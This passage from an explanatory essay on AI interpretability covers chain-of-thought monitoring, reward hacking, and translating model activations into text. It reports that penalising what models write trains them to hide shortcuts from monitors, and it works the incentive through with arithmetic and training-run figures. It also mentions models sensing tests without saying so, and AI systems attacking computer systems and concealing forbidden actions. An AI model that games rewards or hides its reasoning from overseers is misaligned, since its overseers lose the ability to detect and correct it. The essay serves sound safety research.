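Staying below this limit reduces accuracy. Tong and colleagues' model got 37.5% right when it used only the 30 strongest concepts for each photograph, nearly seven percentage points less than the ordinary network. It came close to the ordinary network only when it kept 1,000. The more accurate models in the table therefore use far more than 30 concepts, so the fairest model uses too many for anyone to read.

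Even a list of concepts short enough to read may not improve people's judgment. Tong and colleagues argue that people can follow the debiasing by watching how the concepts' contributions shift. For "frying", "a kitchen timer" lost influence, which makes sense because a timer fits "cooking" just as well. But some large shifts had no apparent connection with frying, and the researchers didn't test whether seeing these shifts helps people spot biased decisions. Such a test would have to include many cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation that merely makes people trust the model more will improve their judgments when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

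### Written reasoning as a chain of concepts

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A chain of thought resembles a concept graph in some respects. Each step uses words that people understand, later steps build on earlier ones, and the model takes its earlier text as input, so the text can affect the answer. People can also change a sentence and let the model continue from there.

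When a language model writes out its reasoning, nobody fixes the list of concepts in advance or labels their correct values, and the steps aren't connected by rules that anyone can inspect. An opaque network computes each word from all the text so far. The network may also work out the answer in its layers without writing down the steps, which is a bypass. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that the written reasoning can leave out what led to the answer.

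Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, used one language model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, during programming tasks. The monitor looked for *reward hacking*, where a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in such monitoring, but warn that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

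How much a monitor can catch depends partly on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the written steps have to carry part of the computation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some changes to the architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase control over the text, as can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

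Developers can also miss the problem because they have no test for it, as with the bypass in the fleet. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### When training rewards a clean record

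When a monitor detects shortcuts well, developers may want to use it in training by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor detects one. In *CoT Monitoring*, this produced more capable and better-behaved models as long as the training pressure was light.

Stronger pressure can spoil the monitor, because a model can avoid the penalty in more than one way. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point, and the penalty for getting caught is 2 points. The monitor catches 90% of shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of those it doesn't. The average gain compared with doing the task properly is:

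shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8

shortcut, not mentioned: 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6

Training favors taking the shortcut without mentioning it in the reasoning, because that scores highest here. The penalty works as intended only if the monitor catches more than half of the unmentioned shortcuts, since their average reward is then negative too. If the model didn't need the mention to take the shortcut, it can drop the mention and still use the shortcut just as well.

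Google found this effect in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions typical of reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

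Taking the 26% as the increase in the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Counting the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a drop of about 10%, while the actual number of hacks rose by a quarter. Counting suspicious words would have been even more misleading, since their number fell much further, perhaps because the model wrote less about each hack.

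This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the explanation is convincing because, in a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the reasoning mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate.

The same could happen to a warning node in a concept model. If developers penalize the car whenever "risky maneuver" is active, training can reduce the number of risky maneuvers, change what activates the node, or send more decisions through the bypass. A concept loss with correct labels discourages changes to what activates the node, but only on scenes like the labeled ones, and it doesn't discourage use of the bypass.

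Developers can instead reward the text for being informative about the output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that raises the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output. This stage uses no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. In other models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. However, reasoning that merely stated the final answer would also count as informative, much like a concept named "braking hard is right".

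### Translating internal activity into text

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change in priorities at Anthropic. One is that a monitor has to look inside a model that no longer writes down what matters, and the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, and researchers have made more progress on translating its activity into text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter directly for safety.

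The translation tools don't use a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The *verbalizer* V receives an embedding h from inside the original model and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* R receives only this description and tries to recover h:

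h → V → description → R → estimate of h

Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to h. All the information R uses about h must pass through the description, so the description acts as a bottleneck made of ordinary language.

This reward doesn't require the words to mean what people take them to mean. V could write "large" for one kind of embedding and "big" for another, and R could learn the difference. Ten such choices would leak 10 bits that no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tested.

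They used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. The team confirmed such findings with independent methods, which is necessary because a fluent description can be wrong. In another experiment, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those without it.

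A readable monitor may not be the best choice for raising an alarm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose single neurons as detectors based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Such a classifier can give a better warning without showing what prompted the warning.

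Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that fails a test of that knowledge may still contain it.

Anthropic already monitors the models its customers use by translating the models' internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
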